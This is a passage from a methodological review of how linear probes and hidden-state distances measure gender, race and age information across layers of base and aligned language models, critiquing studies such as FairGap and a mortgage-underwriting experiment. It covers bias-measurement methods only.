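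When 30% of the texts mentioned the attribute, the last layer was never the best for gender, race, religion or age in either model. Using the best layer instead raised the AUC by 0.009 to 0.060, with larger gains in BERT. In five of the eight combinations of model and attribute, the best layer was the first or second. Hai and Li conclude that auditors should avoid the last layer and scan the others in each model.

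The evidence for avoiding the last layer is weaker than it seems. If all 12 layers were equally good and their scores independent, there would be about a 50% chance that the last layer would not rank first in any of the eight combinations, because (11/12)⁸ ≈ 0.50. With 300 texts, the best layer would beat the last by about 0.05 on average through luck alone. Scores from the same texts are not independent, so the effect of luck is smaller than this, but it could explain some of the smaller gains.

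Chance is unlikely to explain the early peaks. Under the same assumptions, it would put five or more of the eight best layers among the first two only about once in 200 tries. A better explanation is that Hai and Li's method favored the early layers. They averaged the hidden states over all tokens, and the attribute was a word such as "woman" in a short sentence. Their result may not apply to the last token of a long prompt to an aligned model.

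### A later peak for stereotyped answers

Profiles can also peak in the middle of a model. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) used probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether an answer follows a stereotype, rather than a person's age or gender.

In one of their texts, a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the grandson is struggling with the app. The question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The researchers added either the correct answer, "grandson", or the stereotyped one, "grandfather", and averaged the hidden states over the whole sequence. They did this for six social categories in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish.

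From about layer 8, the scores rose above those of probes trained on shuffled labels, which stayed close to 0.5. Macro F1, averaged over categories and languages, peaked at 0.845 in Llama (layer 15), 0.894 in Qwen and 0.899 in Gemma (both between layers 21 and 23), then declined towards the output. Making the penalty on large weights ten times as strong lowered the curves by 0.04 to 0.07 but did not move the peaks, so the choice of penalty does not explain the curves' shape.

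The later start makes sense because a probe can tell whether the answer is the stereotype only from hidden states in which the model has combined the story, the question and the answer, which is much more than a probe for the gender of a name needs. Both family words appear in the text whichever answer follows, and a question about who *was* comfortable would reverse which answer is the stereotype.

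The profile varied more between categories than between languages. Scores were highest for socioeconomic status and lowest for sexual orientation, where several curves stayed almost entirely within the shuffled-label band. OLMo-7B, trained mainly on English, had a much weaker profile. Its peak averaged 0.606, with 0.757 in English and 0.556 across the other three languages.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also estimated how strongly each layer's state influenced the model's answer. They multiplied the difference between the states from two versions of a prompt by the gradient of the answer's score. This estimate peaked at the final layer in all three models, while the probes peaked earlier, by a margin of 36% to 53% of the model's depth.

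Part of that gap comes from how the estimate works. The model computes its next-token scores directly from the last token's final state, so differences there affect the scores immediately. Differences in earlier layers pass through more non-linear steps, which make a gradient estimate less accurate. The gap still shows that the layer where a probe does best need not be the one with the greatest estimated influence.

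### Race in paired mortgage applications

The largest reported change at a final layer comes from an experiment on race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications for Gemma-3-12B-IT, an aligned Google model with 48 layers. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of White Americans, from lists of 15 names each.

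Tripathy and Buckmann prompted the model to act as a mortgage underwriter and answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny, and they blocked every other token. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the White name and 10 in favour of the Black name.

They then recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer and averaged the difference over the pairs:

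μ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

The prompts all ended with the same words, so μ was zero at layer 0. Its length grew to about 1,200 at the penultimate layer and fell to about 8 at the last.

Any two lists of 15 names will produce some average difference, even if race has nothing to do with it. To check for this, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the measurement with both names in each pair drawn from the same racial group. The difference was much smaller, so changing the name does not fully explain the main result.

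They interpret the drop at the last layer as a "fail-safe" that suppresses racial information just before the model answers. Earlier layers do contain a difference that can affect decisions, since adding μ to the states in some middle layers turned nearly all approvals of White-named applicants into denials. But the drop from 1,200 to 8 is poor evidence that the last layer removes anything.

### Why a shorter difference can be just as readable

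A probe's score depends on the separation, which is the distance between the group averages divided by the spread, and not on the distance alone. If the averages are 10 apart and the spread is 5, the separation is 2. Multiplying every hidden state by 100 increases the distance to 1,000 and the spread to 500, so the separation is still 2 and the best possible AUC is still 0.92.

Hidden states do grow in this way, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Tripathy and Buckmann therefore also define a *normalised distance*:

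ρ = ‖μ‖ / [½(‖h̄_Black‖ + ‖h̄_White‖)]

Here h̄ is a group's average state and the double bars mean length. Lengthening all the states by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator equally, so ρ stays the same.

Tripathy and Buckmann report that μ was about 1% of the size of an individual state both at layer 24, where the difference begins to grow, and at layer 46, where it is near its peak. Most of the growth between those layers therefore matches the growth of the states. Calling it an amplification of the racial signal is misleading, at least without evidence that ρ or the separation also rose.

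Even ρ does not measure readability. A 1% difference could be easy to read if the states hardly varied in that direction, or hard to read if credit scores and incomes caused large variation there. Tripathy and Buckmann did not train a probe to predict race, so their measurements do not show how readable it was.

### What the final normalisation does to the stored state

The drop at the last layer could have a simpler cause. Gemma models apply a final normalisation before computing next-token scores. The documentation of EasyDeL, a software library for language models, describes the method used in Gemma: divide the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then apply a learned scale. In symbols, coordinate *j* becomes

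yⱼ = gⱼhⱼ / √(mean of all squared coordinates + ε)

where gⱼ is the learned scale and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

The Hugging Face code for Gemma 2 normalises the last hidden state before adding it to the list of hidden states. Tripathy and Buckmann used the same library for Gemma 3. If it handles Gemma 3's states the same way, the last state in their data is normalised but the penultimate one is not. The drop would then combine the effects of layer 48 and the normalisation, which can't be separated using the listed states alone.

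The normalised distance shows how much of the change could be due to rescaling. If 1,200 is about 1% of a state's length, the states near the peak are about 120,000 long. Gemma-3-12B's vectors have 3,840 coordinates, so dividing each one by its root mean square sets its length to √3,840, or about 62, before the learned scales apply. The table shows what a final difference of 8 would mean for different sizes of learned scale.

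| Stored state | Length of μ | Approximate length of a state | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the peak | 1,200 | 120,000 | 1% |
| Last, learned scales around 1 | 8 | 62 | 13% |
| Last, learned scales around 13 | 8 | 800 | 1% |
| Last, learned scales around 130 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.1% |

The relative difference between the groups shrinks only if the learned scales are larger than about 13. Yen measured a length of 273 for normalised states in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which implies scales of about 4.6. If Gemma's scales were that size, the normalised distance at the last layer would be almost 3%, higher than at layer 46.

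Another finding fits this explanation. Tripathy and Buckmann also measured the cosine similarity of the paired states, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. It was close to 1 throughout but dipped slightly at the last layer. If that layer had simply removed the difference between the states, the similarity should have risen. The dip is only weak evidence about race, because cosine similarity reflects every difference between two names. Unequal learned scales could also cause it by shrinking coordinates that all the states share.

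In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the difference also fell at the last layer, but less than in Gemma. Rescaling would produce this smaller drop if Qwen's states were already much shorter than Gemma's before normalisation. In the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Yen found that the states one layer before the end had an average length of only 393, so normalisation had little to shrink.

Equal approval rates don't require a fail-safe either. The decision depends only on the difference between the scores for "A" and "B". The average gap between the two groups in that difference is

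(u_A − u_B)·μ

where u_A and u_B are the two tokens' stored vectors and μ is taken after normalisation. If μ is at right angles to u_A − u_B, the gap is zero however long μ is. A model can therefore keep racial information in its final state and still treat the two groups alike in this decision.

The last layer may still suppress some racial information. A researcher could test this by recording the state between layer 48 and the normalisation, then comparing ρ, the separation and a probe's AUC before layer 48, after it, and after the normalisation. A fall across layer 48 would support Tripathy and Buckmann's reading. If only the raw length fell, and only across the normalisation, rescaling would be the better explanation.

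The documentation for a model-serving library from the company Modular lists separate options for returning hidden states with and without the final normalisation. A study that reports results for "the last layer" should specify whether its hidden states were taken before or after that normalisation.

### Which studies reached the final layer

Few studies report a probe score for the final layer of an aligned model. Many give only the best layer's score or use a layer near the middle, so they do not show whether the attribute is still readable in the final layer.

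| Study | Models | What the probe predicted | Result at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Three aligned models with 7–8 billion parameters | Race or ethnicity mentioned in the text | 75–78% accuracy with four groups; 90–94% for direct and 76–82% for indirect mentions in clinical notes |
| *It's How You Ask* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Style of wording associated with women or men | Accuracy above 0.960 |
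| *It's How You Ask* | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gender of a sign-off name | 0.61–0.68 in most later layers, with no separate score for the last |
| Hai and Li | GPT-2 Small and BERT, not aligned | Gender, race, religion and age | AUC about 1 with every text marked; 0.009–0.060 below the best layer with 30% marked |

Hu and colleagues report the clearest results for ethnicity. Scores for all three models were far above the 25% expected from guessing among four groups of equal size, so ethnicity was still linearly readable at the end of the models. Without matching scores for earlier layers, it is unclear whether it had become easier or harder to read along the way.

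The evidence for gender is weaker. The high score in *It's How You Ask* is for a writing style, which both men and women can use. The scores for names are modest and come from one small model. Schröder and colleagues' last-layer scores come mostly from models without alignment training, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's score for stated gender in gpt-oss-20b comes from the best-performing layer.

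## Comparing one aligned model with another

Hu and colleagues ran the same texts through three aligned models of similar size and trained the same kind of probe on the final layer of each. No model came first on every kind of text.

| Texts | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic statements about four groups | 74.9% | 78.0% | 75.2% |
| Clinical notes, direct mentions of race | 90.4% | 94.0% | 90.7% |
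| Clinical notes, indirect mentions of race | 81.6% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

On the same texts, the models' scores never differed by more than 6 points. Mistral's scores on direct and indirect mentions differed by 15 points. If two studies use different texts and different models, most of the difference in their scores may come from the texts.

### What to hold constant

| Condition | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
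| Prompts | Use the same texts, labels and train–test split for every model | Scores depend heavily on the texts |
| Chat template | Put the same message inside each model's own template, with the same system message | A foreign template is unfamiliar text, and some templates add a default system message |
| Depth | Probe the same number of layers in each model, at the same relative depths | The best of 64 layers benefits more from luck than the best of 28 |
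| Token position | Use the same position, such as the last token before the reply | The attribute may be easy to read at one token and hard to read at another |
| Probe training | Use the same number of training texts, and tune the penalty on large weights for each model | Longer hidden states give the probe more weights to fit |
| Normalisation | Take every last state before the final normalisation, or every one after it | Normalisation changes the vectors, and by different amounts in different models |

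Matching layers by relative depth is only a convention, and two models may compute quite different things at their halfway points. Comparing readability across all layers is therefore safer than comparing it at a single matched layer.

The comparison also needs an estimate of uncertainty. Since every model processes the same held-out texts, a researcher can repeatedly draw random samples of those texts and recompute the difference between two models on each sample. If the differences fall on both sides of zero, the test doesn't support a ranking. With real conversations, the researcher should sample people instead of texts.

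### Measures that can rank models

AUC is unsuitable for ranking models when it is near 1, because it barely changes once the groups are far apart. Hai and Li recommend ranking models by separation estimated on held-out data, or by AUC on texts with the same marked share and sample size.

Separation has no upper limit, but it depends on how the texts are worded. When the texts were template sentences, separation for race was higher in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (16.9) than in GPT-2 Small (15.4). After a language model paraphrased the sentences, GPT-2 Small had the higher separation, at 8.5 compared with 5.7 for Qwen.

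The other recommendation works less well when the cues are strong. With a marked share of 30%, the AUC for gender ranged from 0.671 to 0.715 across the six models. The AUC of a probe that guesses at random on 300 texts has a standard deviation of 0.033, so a spread of 0.044 could easily be due to chance. Hai and Li's formula also gives nearly the same maximum AUC for every separation above 6.6. Mixing unmarked texts with obvious ones lowers every model's score but does little to show which one separates the groups better. Names and occupations are more useful because they are weak cues, which keeps the separation in a range where AUC still changes with it.

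Researchers can also compare models by measuring the distance between the hidden states of paired prompts that differ only in the attribute. Raw distance depends on the lengths of the hidden-state vectors, so many studies use *cosine distance*, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Cosine distance still depends on how much the two states have in common.

The cosine distance between groups can differ greatly between two models even when a linear probe separates the groups equally well in both. Suppose one model represents a woman's prompt as (10, 1) and a man's as (10, −1), while another represents them as (100, 1) and (100, −1). The distance is about 0.02 in the first model and 0.0002 in the second, but a probe can read gender from the second coordinate in either. Dividing each distance by the distance that a neutral edit produces in the same model would give a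 fairer comparison.

### FairGap: six models as recommenders

*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) used cosine distance to compare six open-weight models. Its benchmark, FairGap, tests whether a model recommends different films, books or games when only the user's stated identity changes. Each prompt lists up to 20 items the user liked and asks for ten new ones. The paired prompts differ in one sentence, such as "The user is a woman" and "The user is a man". The age pairs contrast people in their 20s with people in their 50s, and the race pairs contrast a Black individual with a white individual.

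The *internal shift* compares the hidden states of the last prompt token at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of the model:

internal shift = Σ wₗ (1 − cos(h_A,ₗ, h_B,ₗ))

Here h_A,ₗ and h_B,ₗ are the two prompts' states at depth *l*. The weights wₗ sum to 1 and are proportional to how far a linear probe's AUC at that depth exceeds 0.5.

The *output shift* is 1 minus the *rank-biased overlap* of the two lists of recommendations. Rank-biased overlap compares the first item of each list, then the first two, and so on up to ten. It then averages the share of items in common at each step, giving more weight to the top of the lists. As printed, the formula would give two identical lists an output shift of 0.35. Some reported averages are as low as 0.07, so the code presumably rescales the measure so that identical lists score zero.

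Lu and colleagues also calculate the rank correlation between the two shifts across users. A high correlation would mean that the users whose hidden states change most tend to be those whose recommendations change most.

They report the cosine distances at the four depths but not the probes' AUCs, though their totals give some indication of the AUCs. For race in Mistral, with films, the unweighted average of the four distances is 0.070, the same as the reported internal shift. Several other conditions match equally well, which suggests that the weights were nearly equal and that AUC hardly varied with depth. The most likely reason is that AUC was close to 1 at all four depths, since every prompt states the attribute.

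The next table gives the average output shift for films, books and games, in that order.

| Model | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.72, 0.81, 0.78 | 0.76, 0.87, 0.51 | 0.69, 0.93, 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.47, 0.82, 0.77 | 0.52, 0.93, 0.64 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.40, 0.38, 0.31 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.51 | 0.67, 0.68, 0.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.36, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.53, 0.75, 0.66 | 0.41, 0.88, 0.18 |
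| Llama 8B | 0.29, 0.76, 0.79 | 0.62, 0.73, 0.44 | 0.86, 0.71, 0.51 |
| Dolphin 34B | 0.48, 0.77, 0.84 | 0.56, 0.86, 0.73 | 0.63, 0.85, 0.42 |
| Average | 0.45, 0.68, 0.68 | 0.63, 0.82, 0.58 | 0.71, 0.84, 0.41 |

For films and books, race changed the recommendations most on average and gender least. For games the order was the reverse.

Internal shifts were far smaller. For films, they averaged 0.006 for gender, 0.009 for age and 0.023 for race, with a maximum of 0.070 for race in Mistral. Internal shifts were larger in the 7B Qwen model than in the 32B one. With films and gender, for example, they were 0.0068 and 0.0011, respectively.

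The correlation between the internal shift and the output shift was weak. It ranged from −0.154 to 0.379 across the 54 combinations of model, domain and attribute, and exceeded 0.22 in only 10 of them. When the stated age changed, one user's old and new film recommendations from Llama had nothing in common, although the internal shift was only 0.003. Another user's list barely changed (an output shift of 0.114), despite a larger internal shift of 0.024.

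Lu and colleagues treat a high internal shift with a low output shift as hidden bias that a test of outputs would miss. To show how common this pattern is, they divide users into four groups by whether each shift is high or low. For gender and films in Llama, 23.4% of users showed the pattern with the medians as cut-offs, and 18.4% with the upper quartiles. If the two shifts were unrelated, the expected shares would be 25% and 18.75%. In this condition, the grouping therefore adds little to the finding that the correlation is low.

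### The ranking changes with depth and token

The internal shift combines distances at four depths, and the deepest usually contributes the most. The distances below are for race and films, multiplied by 1,000. Llama is missing because its published distances for race are identical to those for gender at all four depths, which looks like a copying error.

| Model | Quarter | Half | Three quarters | Full |
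|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.11 | 8.14 | 61.7 | 211 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.24 | 6.32 | 140 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.12 | 1.08 | 2.39 | 4.81 |
| Dolphin 34B | 0.05 | 0.42 | 41.4 | 67.7 |

Qwen3 32B has the largest distance of the five models at a quarter of the depth, but the second smallest at full depth. At a quarter and half of the depth, the distances are larger in the 32B Qwen model than in the 7B one for both films and games and all three attributes, so the finding that the smaller model shifts more comes from the later layers. If Lu and colleagues took the last state after the final normalisation, some of the difference at full depth could come from the learned scales, which can shrink the coordinates that the paired states share.

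The Qwen comparison for gender and films also contains an inconsistency. None of the 7B model's four distances exceeds 0.002, so their weighted average can't be the reported 0.0068. The comparison for books doesn't have this problem, and the smaller model's internal shift is again larger for all three attributes (0.003 against 0.001 for gender, 0.005 against 0.003 for age, and 0.004 against 0.001 for race).

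Token position matters at least as much as depth. Lu and colleagues repeated the film test on Llama with three ways of choosing the hidden state:

| Hidden state | Internal shift, gender | Internal shift, race | Correlation with output shift, gender | Correlation with output shift, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the words that state the identity | 0.0398 | 0.0846 | −0.244 | −0.104 |
| Last prompt token | 0.0070 | 0.0030 | 0.064 | 0.289 |
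| Average over the whole prompt | 0.00005 | 0.00007 | 0.181 | 0.166 |

Race produces the larger shift in two of the three rows, and gender in the third. The correlations also change sign. Lu and colleagues conclude that how closely internal shifts align with output shifts depends on the method used to extract the hidden state. This limits what the main results show, because their weak correlation comes partly from using the last prompt token.

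### Would an irrelevant change of wording do the same?

The output shift of 0.45 for gender may look large partly because language models are sensitive to almost any edit. FairGap has no baseline for this sensitivity. Lu and colleagues tried three styles of prompt but compared a woman's prompt with a man's only within each style, so they did not measure how much the recommendations change when the wording changes and the identity doesn't.

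Gan and Dong (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, asked three models to recommend films or songs. They reworded the request in three ways without mentioning identity, and separately kept the original wording but added a sentence giving the user's gender, age or both. For films, rewording shifted Qwen3-8B's list by 0.452, and the identity sentence shifted it by 0.522. Across both domains and all three models, rewording shifted the lists by 0.45 to 0.61, and the identity sentence shifted them by only 0.03 to 0.08 more.

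These numbers are not directly comparable with FairGap's. Gan and Dong used lists of 20 items and compared prompts with and without a stated identity, whereas FairGap compares two stated identities. Still, their results show that a shift of 0.45 could come mostly from general instability. Rewording changed the song lists more than the film lists in every model, yet the extra effect of identity was smaller for songs. Ranking the two domains by raw shift would therefore put them in the wrong order, and the same could happen when ranking models.

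The baseline edit has to be about as large as the identity edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) paraphrased medical cases for Llama 3.1 8B and found that the share of answers that flipped on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of changed tokens rose from 5% to 60%. In another test, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to medical exam questions, and paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

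FairGap's gender prompts differ by a single word, so a control that rewords the whole request would change too much. A pair such as "The user is a member" and "The user is a subscriber" would be a closer match. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a similar control, which inserts "White", "Black" or the irrelevant word "standing" at the same place in a prompt. On one task, averaged over five models, F1 changed by 0.025 for "White", 0.102 for "Black" and −0.008 for "standing".

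Lu and colleagues removed one source of noise by having the models always choose the most probable token. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of clinical agents, reports that this setting eliminated disagreement between repeated runs in three of four locally run models and left a rate of 0.027 in the fourth. But even with this setting, a model can still respond very differently to two prompts with the same meaning.

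Identity still has an effect. Gan and Dong found that the identity sentence moved recommendations towards items more popular with the stated group in all six combinations of model and domain. Yang and colleagues found a clear effect in biographies of professors and nurses, where changing the person's gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" by about 0.5. However, FairGap's output shifts cannot be used to tell which of the six models is most sensitive to identity, because the least stable model would also score high.

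### Smaller internal shifts, larger output shifts

Lu and colleagues also tried to reduce the internal shift directly. They computed the average difference between the hidden states for women and men, then removed the component along that difference from the hidden states in the five layers where the two averages differed most in direction. They measured the result in three conditions.

| Model and domain | Internal shift | Output shift |
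|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3 32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The internal shift fell by a factor of 1.7 in the first condition and almost 8 in the last, while the output shift rose in all three. The paper lists three more conditions for other models, but their values are estimates that assume a similar reduction.

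The experiment shows that a smaller internal shift doesn't guarantee more equal recommendations, so a model shouldn't be ranked as fairer because its internal shift is low. Lu and colleagues see a fundamental tension between internal and output fairness. A simpler explanation is that altering five layers makes the recommendations less stable in general. Removing a random direction from the same layers would test this. If the output shift rose just as much, the result would have little to do with gender.

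### Similar effects in four models

Results agree better across models when researchers compare the relative effects of different cues within each model. *What gives you away*, a 2026 forum post, followed the method of Chen and colleagues to train probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for a user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood. It then edited 48 neutral messages in ten ways, such as adding an emoji, using slang or making the grammar more complex. This gave 520 pairs of messages and 50 average effects, one for each combination of edit and attribute.

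Adding an emoji moved the gender probe's output by 0.62 in log-odds, compared with 0.035 for random edits. The emoji changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. Switching from American to British spelling had almost no effect on any attribute.

The author retrained the probes on three other aligned models and repeated all 520 comparisons. The rank correlation of the 50 effects with those in the original model was 0.91 for Gemma-2-9B, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.92 for OLMo-2-7B. The 31 effects compared for direction had the same direction in all four models. The effects differed more in size. Relative to random edits, the effect of an emoji on the gender probe was 23.4 in the original model, 22.4 in Gemma, 9.9 in the larger Llama and 9.4 in OLMo.

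Some of this agreement may come from the probes' training data. If all the probes were trained on the same role-played conversations, they could have learned the same patterns in how the characters write, including which characters use emojis. A text-only baseline trained on those conversations might show a similar pattern without hidden states. Comparing its 50 effects with those of the probes would show how much of the correlation comes from the language models.

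The post also shows why absolute predictions are hard to compare. The original gender probe gave a neutral message a 94% probability of coming from a man. Adding "As a dad of three" raised this to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to 50%. The two phrases had equal and opposite effects of about 2.75 on the log-odds scale, so the probabilities moved by different amounts because the neutral message started at 94%. A commenter suggested that the male default came from the probe rather than the model. In a follow-up, the model answered "male" 78% of the time when asked directly after a neutral message, while the probe predicted "male" 85% of the time. The default therefore seems to come partly from the model, but a probe's constant term can shift it, so the change from a neutral message is safer to compare than the absolute prediction.

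### What is known about size, family and attribute

The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hai and Li's experiment, the separation for gender rose steadily with size in the GPT-2 models, from 10.4 in the smallest to 18.7 in the largest. But these are base models, and the much bigger aligned Qwen model had a separation of only 8.3. Among the four models that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested, only the smallest had an AUC below 0.98 for stated attributes, and the others were too close to the maximum to rank.

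FairGap's two Qwen models differ in both generation and size, so comparing their internal shifts can't separate the two effects. The size of its Gemma model is also unclear, since the main results list it as Gemma-7B and the steering results list the same scores under Gemma-2-2B. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes from one generation, but they measured outputs rather than hidden states. Changing the gender in a biography had nearly the same effect in both models, about 0.52 in Qwen3-8B and 0.49 in Qwen3-32B. A good test of size would use weak cues and apply the same probe to aligned models of different sizes from one family and generation.

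Model family seems to affect how strongly a cue moves the hidden states more than it affects which cues matter. The forum post's correlations support this, although they come from one set of edits. The two Llama models had the lowest of the three correlations, so sharing a family didn't make models more alike. Hu and colleagues likewise found only modest differences between developers, and the order of the developers changed with the cue.

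The ranking of attributes by how much they change a model's output is not the same everywhere. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) reports that stating a user's gender usually changes recommendations less than stating their age, and suggests that this is because developers have worked hardest on gender bias. FairGap's averages for films and books fit that order, but those for games do not. The wording of the cue also affects the size of the shift. For Llama and films, the output shift for age was 0.620 when the cues described users as in their 20s and 50s, but 0.469 when they gave the ages as 25 and 55. That difference is larger than the difference between the average shifts for age and race in the film domain.

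Published scores from different studies cannot be combined into one ranking. For the gender of a name, *It's How You Ask* reports an accuracy of 0.717 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report an AUC of 0.989 for Magistral. The two studies used different texts, probe training examples and measures, and they rescaled the vectors differently. To find out which model encodes gender more readably, a researcher would have to run both models on the same messages and train both probes the same way.

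## Comparing a model before and after alignment training

Most of the probe scores so far come from aligned models, so they can't show what alignment training changed. Hu and colleagues reached 78% accuracy for ethnicity at the last layer of the aligned Llama 3.1 8B, but a probe on the base version might have reached 60% or 90%. Measuring the change requires a *matched pair*, a base model and the aligned model its developer trained from it.

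Comparing a model with its aligned version avoids several problems of comparing unrelated models. Both versions have the same architecture, pretraining data and number of layers, so layer 15 of one corresponds to layer 15 of the other. If both process the same texts, the text baseline is also the same, and the wording alone can't explain a difference between their probe scores.

Without versions of the same model from before and after alignment training, we can't be sure whether alignment caused a difference. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that the safety-aligned models Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini avoid stereotypes on tasks that look like bias tests but not on other tasks, while Grok-4.1 was biased on all of them. The paper treats Grok as less aligned and concludes that alignment causes the uneven pattern. But Grok has a different developer from the other two models, so its pretraining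 data and architecture probably differ too.

Probing studies have the same limitation. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the more positive of two words, such as "happy" and "sad", then applied them to pairs of nationalities and religions. On Mistral 7B, the probes picked Europe over Africa as the more positive, although the model declined to answer such questions. Tang and colleagues conclude that instruction training does not necessarily remove bias from hidden states, but nearly all their models were instruction-trained, so the results can't show whether the bias was stronger before that training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes how seven aligned models process cultural knowledge from layer to layer, and notes that its probes can't establish the cause of the pattern without a base model for comparison.

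### The prompt can change along with the model

If a researcher gives the base model plain text and the aligned model a chat template, the two models differ in both training and prompt format.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) compares the base OLMo 3 7B model with the versions produced by three successive stages of training. The model was trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. Each version wrote stories about workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. After the first, second and third stages, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times the base model's odds.

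The base model had to continue a first-person description, but the three later versions received an instruction to write a story. The largest increase therefore came when the prompt changed. From the first of these later versions to the last, the odds rose by a factor of only 3.14/2.31 = 1.36. The example answers used in training contained just 7.7% more female words than male ones, and their mentions of the selected occupations were mostly male. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that these data don't explain the first increase. The new prompt might explain some of it.

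A better design comes from Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*. They ran three conditions:

| Condition | Weights | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | Base | Plain text to continue |
| B | Aligned | The same plain text |
| C | Aligned | Chat template |

The difference between A and B measures the effect of training, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of the format. A probing study can use the same conditions, but it should not rely on running the base model with the chat template, because a low score may only mean that the base model had little or no training on the template's markers.

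### Three hypotheses

Alignment training could affect a protected attribute in at least three ways. It could remove the attribute from the hidden states. It could leave the attribute there but suppress its effect on the output. Or it could change when the model represents the attribute, either by making this depend more on the context or by shifting it to different layers. The hypotheses predict different results for a matched pair:

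| Hypothesis | Readability with a clear cue, such as a name | Readability with an ambiguous cue | Effect of the attribute on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Lower after alignment | Lower | Smaller |
| Suppression | Unchanged | Unchanged | Smaller |
| Change in when the model represents it | Unchanged or higher, perhaps at other layers | Lower | Depends on the prompt |

Different hypotheses could be true for different attributes. The pattern may also have already existed in the base model, with alignment changing nothing relevant. Tripathy and Buckmann found equal mortgage approvals despite a racial difference in the hidden states, which looks like suppression, but they studied only aligned models.

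### "Black" and "white" before and after alignment

The most detailed evidence from a matched pair concerns race. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. The explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that, for example, black is more related to "grenade" and white to "walkman". The implicit prompts gave the same two objects and asked the model to assign "black" to one and "white" to the other. Other prompts paired "black" and "white" with pleasant and unpleasant adjectives, or with terms for guilt and innocence. Both versions received the same prompts and always gave their most probable answer.

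| Type of prompt | Base | Aligned | Expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit: agrees with the link between black and the negative word | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit: assigns "black" to the negative word | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

Alignment therefore reduced explicit bias and increased implicit bias. The 49.6% is hard to interpret because a base model that did not follow the question and answered roughly at random might also agree about half the time. The increase in implicit bias is clearer because the base model was already above 50% and the aligned model scored much higher.

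Sun and colleagues suspected the aligned model was processing "black" and "white" as colours. When they added a sentence saying the words were purely colours, the implicit score hardly changed, at 93.6%. When they replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%.

So the 91.4% may not measure racial bias at all. English associates black with bad things in phrases that have nothing to do with people, and a model that processed the words only as colours could reproduce those associations. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. By that standard the increase is real, but it doesn't show that the aligned model has a more negative association with Black people, and the score for names suggests the opposite.

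### How the race-blind score works

Sun and colleagues examined the hidden states of the smaller Llama 3 8B using *activation patching*. They recorded the hidden state for "black" or "white" while the model processed an association prompt. In a second prompt, they asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour, and replaced the placeholder's hidden state with the recorded one. If the recorded state carries racial meaning, the model should become more likely to answer "race".

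They repeated this with states from every layer and averaged the changes in probability. The *race-blind score* is

r = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

where ΔP is the average change compared with the unpatched prompt. Suppose that both answers start with a probability of 0.40, and that patching raises "colour" to 0.55 and lowers "race" to 0.35. The score is then 0.15 − (−0.05) = 0.20. Positive scores mean that the state suggests colour more than race, and negative scores mean the reverse.

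| Source of the hidden state | Base, implicit | Aligned, implicit | Base, explicit | Aligned, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 | −0.051 | 0.005 |
| The same words, described as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 | −0.030 | 0.096 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 | −0.042 | −0.334 |

In the aligned model, the ambiguous words scored almost the same as words that the prompt described as colours, with a correlation of 0.944 across layers. Names evoked race much more strongly in the aligned model than in the base model, which is evidence that alignment did not completely remove the model's representation of race. The results best fit the third hypothesis, that after alignment the model represents race more strongly when a name makes it clear and less strongly when the word could mean a colour.

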